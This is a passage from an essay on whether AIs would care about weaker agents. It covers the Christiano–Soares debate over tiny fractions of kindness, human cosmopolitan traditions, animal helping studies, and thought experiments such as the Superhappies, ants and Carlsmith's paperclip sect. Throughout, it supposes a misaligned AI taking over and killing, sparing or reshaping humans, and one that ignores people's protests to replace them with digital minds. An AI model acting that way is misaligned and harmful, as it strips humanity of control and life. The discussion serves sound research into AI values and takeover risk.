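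Byrnes denies that learning alone produces sympathy. In *Against empathy-by-default*, he disputes the argument that the brain uses its own past rewards to guess how good or bad an unfamiliar situation would be, so it should expect a friend's burnt hand to feel bad because it looks much like one's own. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he argues that a brain that learns from reward would soon notice that the friend's burns never hurt, and would stop treating them as bad. Concern lasts only if an innate drive keeps reinforcing it. For Byrnes, indifference is the default for any learner and needs no more explanation than why people don't care whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves.

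The circuit is still a hypothesis, but the point about learning doesn't depend on the circuit's anatomical details. If Byrnes is right, an AI that learnt purely from reward would not come to care about others just by living among them. Its rewards would have to keep making their welfare matter to it.

Innate drives can't explain why societies with the same biology differ so much over whom to help. Religion is one influence on these differences. In a 2016 study by Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues, 591 people in eight communities, including hunters, herders and farmers, divided coins between distant strangers of their own religion and either themselves or their neighbours. People who believed that their god knew and punished more wrongdoing gave more to the strangers. This is a correlation, and the strangers shared the givers' faith, so it shows at most that religion can extend concern to distant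 fellow believers.

Moral argument can extend people's concern for others further. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned more than a thousand Californian students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, then looked at what they bought on campus. Meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent of purchases among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. The effect is modest, but it benefited chickens and cows that could never repay the students. The argument presumably worked because most of the students already disliked cruelty, so we can infer little from the result about how the same argument would affect a mind without that dislike.

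### A millionth and a trillionth

In the comments under Soares's 2023 essay, Christiano made a numerical argument from the human case. He set aside trade and acausal bargaining and considered only kindness, by which he meant caring whether existing weak agents get what they want. He measured it by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on them, which is the e of the earlier formula restricted to these agents. Soares renamed this kind of caring "pseudokindness" because he thought the ordinary word had too many other associations.

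Christiano estimated that humans would collectively devote far more than a millionth of their resources to weak agents. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to them. Humans are the only smart minds anyone has observed, so he asked what justified such confidence that AIs would be at least a million times less kind.

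These tiny fractions matter because a superintelligence might have so many resources. The Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's light. If an AI enclosed the Sun and gave people a billionth of its output, they would have about twice the sunlight the Earth receives now. A trillionth would be only about 1/450 of the present sunlight, too little to keep the biosphere alive. Christiano put the threshold in about the same place, and doubted that humans would have to die if AIs were kind at the level of a billionth.

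Spending by animal charities alone exceeds Christiano's figure for humans of one millionth. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is about $120 million. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals spends well over $200 million a year, and charities that campaign for farmed animals spend perhaps $300 million worldwide, or 2.5 millionths of output. The share is much larger if conservation counts. *Financing Nature*, a 2020 report by the Paulson Institute and others, put conservation spending at $124 billion to $143 billion in 2019, about one and a half thousandths of that year's output. However, much of this money protects landscapes and species that people enjoy or depend on, rather than what individual animals want.

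The same species kills more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Most are chickens, and most of the chickens come from factory farms. Meat sells for more than a trillion dollars a year, over $3,000 for every dollar that goes to campaigning for farmed animals. Christiano had anticipated this, saying that people kill cows because it meaningfully helps them achieve other goals, and that they would not do it for arbitrarily insignificant reasons.

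That is a fair defence of the number, but it makes it less comforting. An agent can be more than a millionth kind and still treat most of the weak agents in its power terribly, because protecting them would take more resources than it is willing to give up. With an e of one millionth, a superintelligence that owned a galaxy would spare the Earth, but one that had not yet left the Earth would not spare it if that meant giving up most of what it had. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, partly because of the rapid industrialization and conflict that could accompany it.

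### Whether human kindness was a fluke

Soares argued in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that human kindness depends on details an AI is unlikely to share. He granted that kindness has been useful, since sociopaths have not taken over the population and people are good at detecting partners who only pretend to care. But kindness helped our ancestors by making alliances easier, and an agent could get the same benefit by building a record of honesty, letting others inspect its mind or merging with its allies. Even minds that do adopt some of their partners' goals could differ in how much of those goals they adopt, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating anger them. Empathy may depend on people using the same mental machinery to understand themselves and others, which an AI might not do.

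Soares also thought that reflection could destroy whatever kindness an AI began with. Suppose an AI is nice to people it deals with directly, but reaches ruthless conclusions when it thinks about game theory in general. A human who noticed this conflict might extend the niceness, but the AI might decide the theory was right and remove the niceness as a mistake. Soares admitted that each of his examples was implausible, and used them to illustrate how much the result would depend on how a mind resolves its conflicts.

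Yudkowsky has given a similar list of about ten circumstances behind human kindness. People needed to trade favours but were not clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship. They lived among allies, used empathy to predict them, and acquired religions and a belief in objective morality. Christiano thought the length of the list counted against Yudkowsky's conclusion, because it is odd to name five plausible and independent ways to produce kindness and then conclude that kindness is extraordinarily rare.

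Whether he is right depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten causes, each occurring independently in one in ten intelligent species. If any one is enough to make a species slightly kind, about 65 per cent of species will be (1 − 0.9^10). If all ten are necessary, only one in ten billion will be. Christiano saw no sign that human kindness required a special combination of causes, since each cause on the list seemed to contribute something by itself. The more such contributions there are, the more they average out, and the less likely humans are to be an extreme case.

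This is persuasive about other evolved species, but the assumption that the causes are independent is doubtful for AIs. A single fact, such as never having evolved in a group of vulnerable animals, could remove most of the causes at once. Christiano replied that machine learning has causes of its own, including imitation of humans and rewards for treating them well. "Experiments on AI systems" considers whether those work.

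He also expected tiny amounts of kindness to survive because they take so few resources. If a lineage spent a millionth of its resources on others, and so grew a millionth more slowly than its rivals in each generation, its size relative to theirs would take nearly 700,000 generations to halve. That selection pressure against kindness is negligible over human history, but it might not be if AIs redesign their successors many times a day or deliberately search for waste.

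Another objection is that humans ask whether AIs would be kind only because humans happen to be kind themselves. Every species has peculiarities and might be tempted to think its own are common. Christiano agreed that this objection would hold for art, since we would never have asked whether AIs like art if humans hadn't liked it first. But he argued that any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, will want to know whether the AI is going to kill it, so the question doesn't come from human kindness. Soares thought this reply might work for a crude form of caring, such as granting every wish within a budget. He was much more sceptical about doing right by others in the way humans find reasonable, because he suspected that humans had picked out that standard only because it was their own. "Thought experiments about alien ways of caring" covers his objection that caring has many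 forms.

One observation still can't support much. If we know nothing about how common kind minds are and treat every proportion as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession gives a two-thirds chance that the next mind will be kind after we have seen one kind mind. But the rule assumes that both minds come from the same source, which is what the two sides disagree about. A philosopher in the Ant Queen's Horde could also apply it to her own species and conclude that the next mind will probably be merciless. Christiano needed much less than two thirds, however, because he was objecting to estimates close to zero, and the human case is a reasonable objection to those.

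Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Natural selection shaped humans mostly before they were intelligent enough to work out when kindness was useful, and they became intelligent too recently for selection to remove the kindness that wasn't. Developers, however, keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so an AI that can tell exactly when kindness is useful might lose it in all other situations. Christiano thought this would happen only if kindness was a disadvantage in training, but he agreed that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability would eventually stop being kind.

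Soares replied in part that humans are not an example of pseudokindness. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. In his view, people who help weaker beings nearly always want to improve them as well. Christiano answered that ordinary people would try something else if they found that their help was unwelcome, and that most would not impose a change the recipients considered as bad as death.

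History offers some support to both of them. Missionaries and colonial officials often overrode the people they said they were helping, but many people have also campaigned to leave isolated tribes alone. Reflection would have to remove nearly all of our kindness to bring it down to the trillionth that Christiano attributed to his opponents' AIs. If our kindness started at a millionth and fell by 99 per cent, it would still be ten thousand times greater than that.

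Soares did change his view a little. He accepted that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way would give them a decent chance of an enjoyable future. By the end of the exchange he also thought that concern for existing agents might be common enough to deserve odds of at least one in a thousand. But he concluded from this that an AI was more likely than he had thought to keep people around and warp them into something it preferred.

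### How aliens might compare with AIs

Kindness might be common among evolved species but rare among AIs. Christiano summarized Yudkowsky's position as roughly a 5 per cent chance that evolved aliens would be nice and almost no chance that machine-learning systems would be. Soares published fuller estimates in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), which his colleague Rob Bensinger expanded from a shorter draft. Bensinger asked how well the future would go under different rulers, and the percentages below are converted from Soares's rough odds. "Pretty good" means at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.

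| Who controls the future | Pretty good or better | Conscious life, but less good | Little or no conscious life | Worse than an empty universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans who never build superintelligence and meet no rivals | 85 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| A random alien species with an AI that serves its goals | 46 | 22 | 27 | 5 |
| A misaligned AI that humans built | about 0 | 10 | 90 | about 0 |

Soares thought a random alien species had nearly an even chance of producing something pretty good, though he called his numbers unstable and off the cuff. So he wasn't defending human values against every alternative. He expected aliens to do better than AIs because similar processes would have shaped their values and ours.

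A good alien future need not include kindness to humans. Soares guessed that most aliens would not be happy to meet us, that many would trade grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller number would be friendly. He thought a species' friendliness depended on three things in its past: its members succeeded through ties beyond the family, they were too stupid to calculate the reproductive value of each favour, and they became powerful before selection could shrink their circle of concern again. The last two conditions are close to the argument Christiano found compelling. Soares could only guess how often all three occur together.

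### Separate beginnings

Cosmopolitan ideas appeared outside Greece as well, which makes them look less like an accident of one culture. Greek thinkers reached them early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato has the sophist Hippias tell a group of Athenians and foreigners that they are all kinsmen by nature and that only convention divides them. The early Stoic Chrysippus limited citizenship of the cosmos to the wise, but later Stoics in Rome extended it to every human because all humans can reason.

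In China, Mozi taught in the fifth century BCE that people should care about other families and states as they do about their own. His followers became known for helping small states defend themselves against large ones. Mencius, a Confucian of the next century, thought this doctrine denied the special love people owe their parents. Yet he held that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, whoever the child's parents were. In another of his stories, a king sees a frightened ox on its way to sacrifice and tells his servants to use a sheep instead. Mencius tells him that he spared the ox because he had seen it but not the sheep, and urges him to extend the same feeling to his people.

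India went further in including animals. Jains and Buddhists taught non-violence towards all living things. In the third century BCE, after a conquest whose slaughter he publicly regretted, the emperor Ashoka had inscriptions carved announcing medical care for people and animals in his own lands and across the border. According to another inscription, his kitchens had cut the number of animals killed each day to two peacocks and sometimes a deer.

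These traditions developed within a few centuries of one another and with little contact at first, so they are good evidence that cosmopolitan concern does not depend on one culture. They are much weaker evidence about minds in general, because Greek, Chinese and Indian philosophers all had human brains and childhoods. In his argument about the well, for example, Mencius reminded his readers of a feeling they already had instead of trying to prove that a stranger's child matters.

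Other animals provide a better test of convergence. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats will free a trapped stranger of their own strain but not one of an unfamiliar strain. Rats raised entirely among another strain helped strangers of that strain but not of their own. Some birds also help others, though birds and mammals last had a common ancestor more than 300 million years ago. In an experiment by Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern (2020), African grey parrots passed a neighbour tokens that it could exchange for food, though they got nothing for it themselves. Blue-headed macaws in the same experiment rarely did this.

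Helping companions has therefore probably evolved several times, but not in every clever social animal. None of these animals has shown concern for minds it found strange, and the rats' behavior suggests that helping depends largely on familiarity. All of them also evolved in groups and raised young. Convergence among such animals makes kind aliens more likely, but it doesn't show that a mind with a very different history would also become kind.

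### How far the concern extends

Charlie Crimston and colleagues (2016) developed a scale to measure how far people extend moral concern. Respondents place 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, criminals, chimpanzees, fish, trees and coral reefs, in an inner circle, an outer circle, the fringes or outside. Each placement scores from three points for the inner circle down to none for outside, so totals range from 0 to 90. People with higher scores were more willing to put humanitarian and environmental causes before their own and their country's interests, and more likely to say they would sacrifice their lives for outsiders. These associations held after the researchers controlled for empathy and other moral attitudes.

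Adam Waytz and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to divide 100 units of moral concern among 16 groups, which ranged from immediate family to everything in existence. Liberals gave more units to distant groups and non-human things, and conservatives gave more to people close to them. The difference remained when participants could give out as many units as they liked, so it didn't come only from having to divide a fixed total. Participants didn't have to act on their answers, and someone who expresses moral concern for fish may still eat them. But the results show that cosmopolitan concern varies a great deal among people with the same evolutionary past.

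The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks an AI with unfamiliar goals could be more impartial than humanity, based on how people behave. Few people try to improve the world impartially, and most spend their money on comfort and security for themselves and their families. When people deliberately bring conscious creatures other than their own children into existence, it is usually to use them, as with animals raised for meat.

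He is right about the standard, and his point usefully corrects any comparison between a real AI and an idealized human, but it doesn't show that an AI would meet it. Weak concern can also achieve a good deal when it is widespread, because people can vote for protections that few of them would pay for alone. If an AI that controlled everything had only weak concern, it would have no fellow citizens to make up for that.

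### When the circle shrinks

Moral concern has not widened steadily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Augustine adopted the Stoic idea of a universal city but limited its citizenship to those who love God. Some early modern lawyers held that all people naturally feel fellowship with one another, and others used this supposed bond to justify wars against peoples whose customs they called unnatural. Even Kant, whose moral community was broad, defended European colonialism until the mid-1790s.

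In November 1933 Germany's Nazi government passed one of the strictest animal protection laws of its time. Less than two years later it stripped German Jews of their citizenship, and it later murdered millions of people. So a society can extend concern to some weak agents while withdrawing it from others. Gwern Branwen also points out in his essay *The Narrowing Circle* that stories of moral progress tend to leave out the dead, ancestors and gods, to whom many earlier societies gave far more consideration than modern ones do.

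Byrnes's theory explains some of this. He says sympathy can fail when people don't think about the victims, don't see them as people, regard them as enemies or as unimportant, or wrongly believe they are doing well. Sympathy can even encourage these failures, because a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about and people can avoid that feeling by looking away. He suggests that people often help anyway because they enjoy the thought of others admiring their compassion. If so, people with the same innate drives will be less kind in a society that admires cruelty.

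### Descendants who change

If values can shift this much within one species, human descendants may end up with values as strange to us as an AI's. The economist Robin Hanson used this possibility against Yudkowsky and Soares when their book appeared. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) took them to be arguing that we can predict little from a mind's training or natural selection about what it will want in new circumstances, that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us, and that happy or otherwise valuable minds are rare. He objected that the same argument would apply to any descendants whom selection or training had changed, including biological ones. By their reasoning, we would have to prevent every future population that was larger than ours and different from it.

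Some people had told him that AIs were special because they would change faster, or because human desires are harder to reshape. He answered that culture also changes human values quickly, and that he saw no reason to measure change by years rather than by how much the creatures living through it experience. He also doubted that we can learn nothing about an AI's later goals from its training, and that we can influence AIs only early on.

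One of the book's authors replied in the comments with an analogy to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't make a working engine, but engineers who understand an engine can still improve its design. Likewise, beings who love fun can deliberately create others who love it, while random changes would ruin the result. Hanson asked whether such informed changes were any more feasible for biological descendants than for AIs.

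Hanson's question exposes a gap, because nobody designed the moral changes of the past two thousand years, and many people are glad of them. But those changes weren't random, because each generation began with nearly the same brain as the one before and grew up in its care. Even the societies that most cruelly excluded others from moral concern were full of people who loved their children and friends. Reformers could appeal to that sympathy, as Mencius did with the king and his ox. If future people edit their genes or copy their minds into computers, they may lose this common starting point, and Hanson's comparison between them and AIs would then be much closer.

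## Thought experiments about alien ways of caring

Philosophers and writers on AI have imagined several minds that do not share our sympathies but still genuinely care about others in their own way. Many people recoil from these minds anyway. They may object to the amount of care (how much weight others get), its scope (which others get it) or its interpretation (what the mind takes to be good for them).

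### The Superhappies

Yudkowsky published the novella *Three Worlds Collide* in instalments in early 2009, partly to illustrate his views on metaethics. A human starship investigating a nova meets two alien species at once. The crystalline Babyeaters eat most of their children while the children are conscious and in agony, and they regard this as the essence of goodness. The Superhappies, who are far more advanced, have removed suffering from their own lives, but they feel whatever others feel, including pain. It hurts them to learn that humans still put up with bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles.

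The Superhappies propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat only offspring that were not yet conscious. Humans would give up their pain and embarrassment, and would join the Superhappies in eating unconscious young as a concession to the Babyeaters. The Superhappies would acquire a sense of humour and learn to make art that humans enjoy. The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies prepare to change them anyway.

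A Superhappy could defend itself by saying that it asks nobody to make a sacrifice it won't make itself, and that human children never agreed to feel pain. The Superhappies' envoy promises to answer any child who calls for pain to stop, even if that takes 65,536 ships. Humans cannot easily dismiss the argument about children, because their own commander has just said much the same about the Babyeaters. He said he would like to respect their choices as a species, but that their children are unwilling victims.

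The Superhappies are more cosmopolitan than almost any human in how much they care and how many they care about. They would rewrite their own desires for the sake of strangers, and they exclude nobody who can suffer. People object to how they interpret giving somebody what they want. You can do this by changing the world or by changing the person's desires, and the Superhappies are ready to change the desires without permission. A woman who thinks grief is part of love does not get what she wants by becoming someone who never grieves, even if that new person is delighted.

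One reader of *The Super Happy People*, the third instalment, noticed a double standard. The Superhappies could edit their own empathy so that other people's pain no longer hurt them, but they would rather not complicate it while other solutions remain. Humans have the same sort of reason to keep their pain, since they don't know how to remove it without damaging other things they value. A reader of *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth instalment, suggested a milder treaty, under which pain would be off by default but anyone could switch it back on. This would address the worry about children, and anyone who claimed to respect other people's choices would find it hard to reject.

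Another reader wondered what would happen to the Superhappies if they kept meeting species that all shifted their values in the same direction. Every species that joins them faces a similar problem. Suppose the first three species each contribute a third of the shared values, and each later species contributes as much as the whole civilization it joins. The human share then halves at each later meeting, and after ten of them it is one part in 3,072. Very little of what humans cared about would be left, though no one had set out to destroy it.

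Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity accepts the bargain. In the other, the crew blow up the sun of a human colony to cut the aliens' route to Earth. Fifteen billion people live there, and there isn't time to evacuate even a tenth of the children. Just before this, the colony's president hears that the Babyeaters share their science freely, and remarks that they sound much nicer than the other alien species.

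Yudkowsky told his readers that the Superhappies were as nice as aliens could be while remaining utterly opposed to human values, and he noticed that some readers agreed with them. One reader thought that eating young that had never been conscious was not so bad compared with the consequences of refusing. Another thought the bargain was absurdly one-sided, since people value their identity far more than alien jokes. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on the fan wiki All The Tropes, argues that the plot undermines its message. People usually dislike the idea of artificial bliss because it would end friendship and discovery, but the Superhappies have friends, create new things and are thrilled to meet strangers.

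The story's humans have also changed, and their society accepts non-consensual sex, which appals most readers. A commenter on *Interlude with the Confessor* thought this was meant to make readers feel what it means to alter a fundamental value, and that readers should find the Superhappies' changes abhorrent for the same reason, though the next commenter had never found the Superhappies all that abhorrent.

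### Ways of caring a little

Soares's dispute with Christiano was about much smaller amounts of concern. Soares imagined an AI that devotes a trillionth of its resources to granting the wishes of existing weak agents. He thought only the most careful people would use their wishes without ruining themselves. Many teenagers, for example, have foolish philosophies that some would commit to permanently if they could. He also asked what such an AI would do for a baby, which wants milk and warmth but has no wish to grow up because it has no idea what that means. The AI would have to either keep the baby a baby forever or act on something other than the baby's present preferences.

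The AI could say that it gave people exactly what they asked for and did not presume to know better. The amount and scope of its care might be adequate, so the objection must again be to how it interprets caring.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe more cases in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They offer these as illustrations rather than forecasts, since they don't expect an AI to care about people even this much. The table lists a defence for each AI.

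| What the AI does for people | What it could say for itself | What people would object to |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfils their spite and vengeance along with their love | It does not judge between one desire and another | Interpretation |
| Governs them forever by the values of the 2020s | It keeps faith with the people who trained it | Interpretation |
| Lets them grow, but steers them towards its own odd tastes | Every upbringing steers a child somewhere | Interpretation |
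| Counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes | It has no prejudice in favour of large animals | Scope |
| Copies their minds into a small computer and leaves them to whoever seizes control of it | It can spare little matter, and it respects their independence | Amount and interpretation |

If an AI cared about nematodes as well as people, humanity's share could be tiny even if the AI set aside a generous amount for weak agents. In 2019 Johan van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated that the world's soils hold about 57 billion of these tiny worms for every human. Suppose an AI spent a millionth of its resources on weak agents and gave each worm as much as each person. Humanity would get less than two parts in a hundred million billion of the AI's resources, over 50,000 times less than the trillionth in Soares's example.

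Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a small preference for human freedom would stay separate from everything else an AI wanted. People who love nature would probably change it if they could, for instance by eliminating mosquitoes that kill children or anaesthetising animals that insect larvae are eating alive. An AI that was fond of humans might likewise want to change them. If so, a slightly kind AI would differ from a kind person with very few resources, because its other goals would influence how it used those resources.

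Another commenter suggested that if an AI picks up a trillionth of human kindness, it might also pick up a trillionth of the pleasure humans take in their enemies' suffering or in power over others. In that case, the commenter thought, it might be better for the AI to kill everyone. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He was disputing only the claim that it would be too indifferent to spare them.

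Soares illustrated his doubt about human kindness with fish, then extended it to aliens. If we met some young aliens, we could fulfil their desires, leave them alone to mature, or influence their development by teaching them the meaning of friendship. He guessed that we would teach them friendship and say we were giving them the best thing we had, but the aliens might complain about us just as humans complain about the Superhappies.

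### Asking the beneficiary

Christiano thought Soares was making an ordinary ability sound rare. He asked Soares to imagine humans approaching a weaker species that can communicate clearly, has preferences about as coherent as ours, and has nothing we need to kill it for. One member of the species says the humans gain nothing by murder and seem to care a tiny bit about being nice, so they may let everyone get on with their lives on a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is certain the humans will have strong opinions about how the society should look and will change it into something as bad as death.

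Christiano thought the first speaker understood kindness better. People who try to respect somebody's preferences usually think about autonomy and self-determination, so they consult that person and stop if the help is unwelcome. He allowed that some utilitarians might continue anyway, but considered this peculiar to them.

A rule of stopping when told to would block the Superhappies' plan, since the Babyeaters have said no, but it would do less to protect people from a wish-granting AI, because they accept what it offers. Soares replied that this was the case he had in mind. Creatures whose preferences are not very consistent may approve every step in a long series of changes and end up with a result they would have rejected at the outset. If an AI offers someone a hundred successive changes, each of which preserves 98 per cent of their outlook, and they gladly accept each one, only about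 13 per cent of the original outlook remains.

To prevent this, Soares thinks, the helper must work out what the creature would want on reflection (its extrapolated volition) and check each step against that. He thought an AI was much less likely to care about extrapolated volition than about preferences in some looser sense. Christiano answered that an AI doesn't have to go that far just to avoid killing everyone. Both points seem right. An AI with only a crude respect for people's preferences could notice that they don't want to die, but it would need a much subtler respect to keep them from being slowly talked out of everything they value.

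Another commenter thought Soares was making even the subtle kind look too hard. The commenter argued that anyone afraid of harming the aliens could leave them alone, and that anyone who cares about the aliens' preferences can also care about how the aliens would choose to reflect on those preferences, since that choice is a preference too. On this view, doing right by a person means doing what that person would mean by "doing right by me".

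That rule is short and mentions nothing peculiar to humans, such as friendship or pleasure, which makes it easier to believe that a mind without our history could follow it. It still leaves the helper with decisions to make. A young man might reflect one way after a year in a monastery and another after a year in the army, and he may have no opinion about which year should count. In a footnote, the supplement concedes that developers would not have to list every human value if they could give an AI a goal that pointed at people and at whatever those people were trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity might manage this one day, but not with present methods.

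Leaving others alone also has drawbacks. One commenter proposed strict non-intervention as a first approximation to what Soares called pseudokindness. The AI would seal off a world, let it run indefinitely, and admit only outside influences that would not corrupt it. This is close to Critch's norm of respecting boundaries. But the commenter pointed out that a sealed world can still ruin itself. If a plague broke out inside, the sick would have reason to doubt that the AI valued them at all.

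### Existing minds and possible ones

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that concern for the minds that happen to exist would survive much reflection. He thought it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI of roughly human ability would have something like ordinary kindness. But as the AI became far more capable and revised its concepts, it might see no reason to favour creatures that were alive in 2022 over all the creatures it could make instead. He thought he too would probably reach that conclusion. The AI might also judge people against its own ideal human. In an example Habryka called very speculative, a language model's ideal might be a process far better than any person at producing internet text.

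Such an AI could claim to be more cosmopolitan than we are. It could argue that we give people special consideration because they were born, and that it has outgrown this prejudice. Humans would object that the scope of its concern is too wide, not too narrow as is usual.

The effect on existing people could be as drastic as under Sidgwick's principle. Suppose the resources that keep one human alive could support a thousand digital minds, each as happy as the human. An AI that counted all these beings equally and tried to maximize their total happiness would give humans nothing, because the same resources would produce a thousand times as much happiness if spent on digital minds. To get even a small share, existing people would need a claim to resources that holds when others could use them to produce more happiness.

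Christiano took Habryka to be predicting that people who thought for long enough would replace existing creatures with something better. He called this attitude utilitarian, or at least impartial, and did not believe that reflection would remove 99 per cent of human kindness towards those who exist. Habryka rejected the label. He compared himself to somebody telling a pre-modern audience that people in the future would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. The audience would be shocked, but the people of the future would not feel that they had abandoned a value, because they would have learnt that "gods" did not describe anything they cared about well. Habryka expected people to reach the same conclusion about "existing", "agent" and "preferences".

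The comparison is not entirely fair, because there were no sky gods to object when people stopped making sacrifices to them. If an AI decided that human preferences were a confused idea, eight billion people would still be telling it to stop. However, Habryka's argument requires only that the AI stop regarding their protests as important, even if it is aware of them, and concepts of what is important do change.

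One reply was that an AI that started with any kindness would guide its own development towards something recognizably kind, since no agent would knowingly reason its way to a result that horrified it. Habryka agreed that the process would not horrify the AI, but he expected it to horrify him, as he was already horrified by the reasoning that leads some effective altruists to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter. Someone else observed that nice people don't try to be as nice as possible, so they need not take niceness to its limit.

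Another commenter was willing to disappear if, on reflection, the resources would be better used elsewhere, but would probably want to keep alive anybody who preferred not to die. This gives existing people the claim they need against being replaced, because replacement would frustrate their wish to go on living, while people who never come to exist have no such wish.

That claim might not extend to their descendants. A commenter who loathed factory farming, and would spend a large part of their resources to end it, also said they would not mind a future without chickens. An AI with the same attitude to people might look after everyone now alive but see no reason for more people to exist.

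### Humans in the service of ants

A mind can consult its beneficiaries only if they can understand the question. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who are devoted to ants and do what the ants would want "by the ants' own concepts", which may differ from what humans think is good for ants. He does not try to explain how the ants made humans this way. Through seven short memoirs by such humans, he asks whether any version of the arrangement would satisfy the ants.

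In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and throw spears at anteaters. They never develop science, so when the ants begin to die of a disease, the humans don't know what to do and are not especially troubled. The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, and they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They release each anteater beside a colony so that they can enjoy killing it, and sometimes it eats many ants first. If the ants could understand this, they would prefer to have no humans at all.

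The next three memoirs restrict the humans to prevent such surprises, and in each a fungus destroys many colonies. In one, the humans identify the fungus but keep to the familiar tasks of building bridges and killing predators. In another, they may only give the ants information, and they can communicate where food is but not what an infection is. In the last, they may take only actions that an ant would recognize, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal drug.

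The sixth memoir is set among laboratories on Mars. Humans are expanding through the galaxy to protect the ants, who remain on Earth because the Ant Hill is sacred and nobody may alter it or move it into space. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has concluded, with some controversy, that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. At 99.5 per cent of the speed of light, ten years would pass in the colonies for every year on board.

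The humans would say that they have given the ants everything. Their care is generous but narrow, since they make the whole galaxy serve one kind of insect and would spear an anteater. Most of what goes wrong for the ants comes from how the humans interpret what ants want. Conitzer doubts that there is always a fact about what the ants would want, because an ant that could understand a spaceship would be a very different creature. If the Council gave up on working this out and maximized the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them, not the ants' idea.

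This is a problem for anyone who would settle disputes about interpretation by asking what the recipients would want on reflection. It is less serious when only the means are beyond the recipients' understanding. An ant cannot understand an antifungal drug, but if ants want anything, they want the colony to survive. Similarly, a vet can treat a dog that does not understand antibiotics. The spaceships are a harder case because the goal, and not just the means, is new to the ants.

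People may also have a better chance than ants of following what a superintelligence tells them. Conitzer considers whether, with effort and help, we could learn enough to contribute usefully to its decisions. He isn't convinced, and points out that after a century physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics. But many people have a clear opinion about nuclear weapons without understanding quantum mechanics.

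### Neighbours who love paperclips

In *Being Nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer), Carlsmith imagines the humans-who-like-paperclips, a sect that arose in the sixties and has a very alien goal. They are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and they mainly want to use their money to make paperclips. They fill their gardens and garages with neatly sorted boxes of them, and the richer members own warehouses.

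They could say that their paperclips are nobody else's business. A liberal society lets their neighbours listen to noise music, collect stamps or watch bad television. Carlsmith calls the wish to interfere with such things a meddling preference, meaning a preference about what other people do within a sphere that is properly theirs. Utilitarians have many such preferences, at least in theory, because they care about the amount of well-being everywhere, including in their neighbours' homes.

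Carlsmith uses the sect to separate two fears about AI. One is that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will come to control the future and fill it with things worthless to us. Someone who worries only that an AI has the wrong values may miss the difference.

To isolate the second fear, he supposes that the sect's members are cleverer and better organized than everyone else. They make the whole world richer through honest trade and good citizenship, and gradually become more powerful than all other groups combined. We somehow know that they will never break the rules. Everyone else can pursue happiness in a private domain that is enormous by today's standards, but most of the universe's resources become paperclips.

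Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of loss from a massacre, because distant galaxies do not belong to us. Fighting a murderous AI is like defending a country from an invader, whereas competing with the sect is more like racing another country to settle empty land, and does not justify the same violence. If we attacked the sect to stop it from making paperclips, we would be the ones violating boundaries.

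Humans would object to how little the sect does for anyone's flourishing except its own, although it respects everybody. Whether its members have cosmopolitan concern depends on why they respect others. If they regard other people's rights purely as limits on what they may do, they may not value how things go for others at all. Yet many people would rather live beside them than beside the Superhappies, even though the Superhappies' concern for strangers is unlimited.

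Carlsmith acknowledges that respect for boundaries is not a complete ethics either. People may not torture children in their own homes, and they should not be allowed to torture digital minds on their own computers. It is also unclear whether wild animals own their territory, or whether a government could tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor staple lovers. Deciding such cases requires human values, or at least values that not every mind shares, and Carlsmith does not claim that other intelligent agents would converge on them.

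Carlsmith also notices that Yudkowsky chooses examples in which the aliens cause suffering. In a podcast interview, Yudkowsky asked the host, Lex Fridman, to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens, and tried to persuade him to take over their world. To make this tempting, Yudkowsky gave the aliens something like factory farming, just as he had given the Babyeaters conscious, suffering children. Carlsmith asks what Fridman should do if the aliens were peaceful, felt no pain and little happiness, and used all their resources to make paperclips. He thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone, and perhaps escape to another planet.

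Christiano thought paperclips were a misleading example in another way. If they stand for whatever strange and varied things an AI might want, he found it much harder to dismiss a future full of them, and easier to remember that humans and AIs could have been in each other's position. Soares said he meant his parable of the puppet shows, in which an AI fills the galaxies with elaborate performances that nobody watches, to answer this. Christiano replied that the parable is persuasive because the AI's values sound silly and because the AI kills everyone along the way. Carlsmith's sect kills nobody, so it better tests how much we mind the paperclips themselves.

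### Giving weight to everyone's preferences

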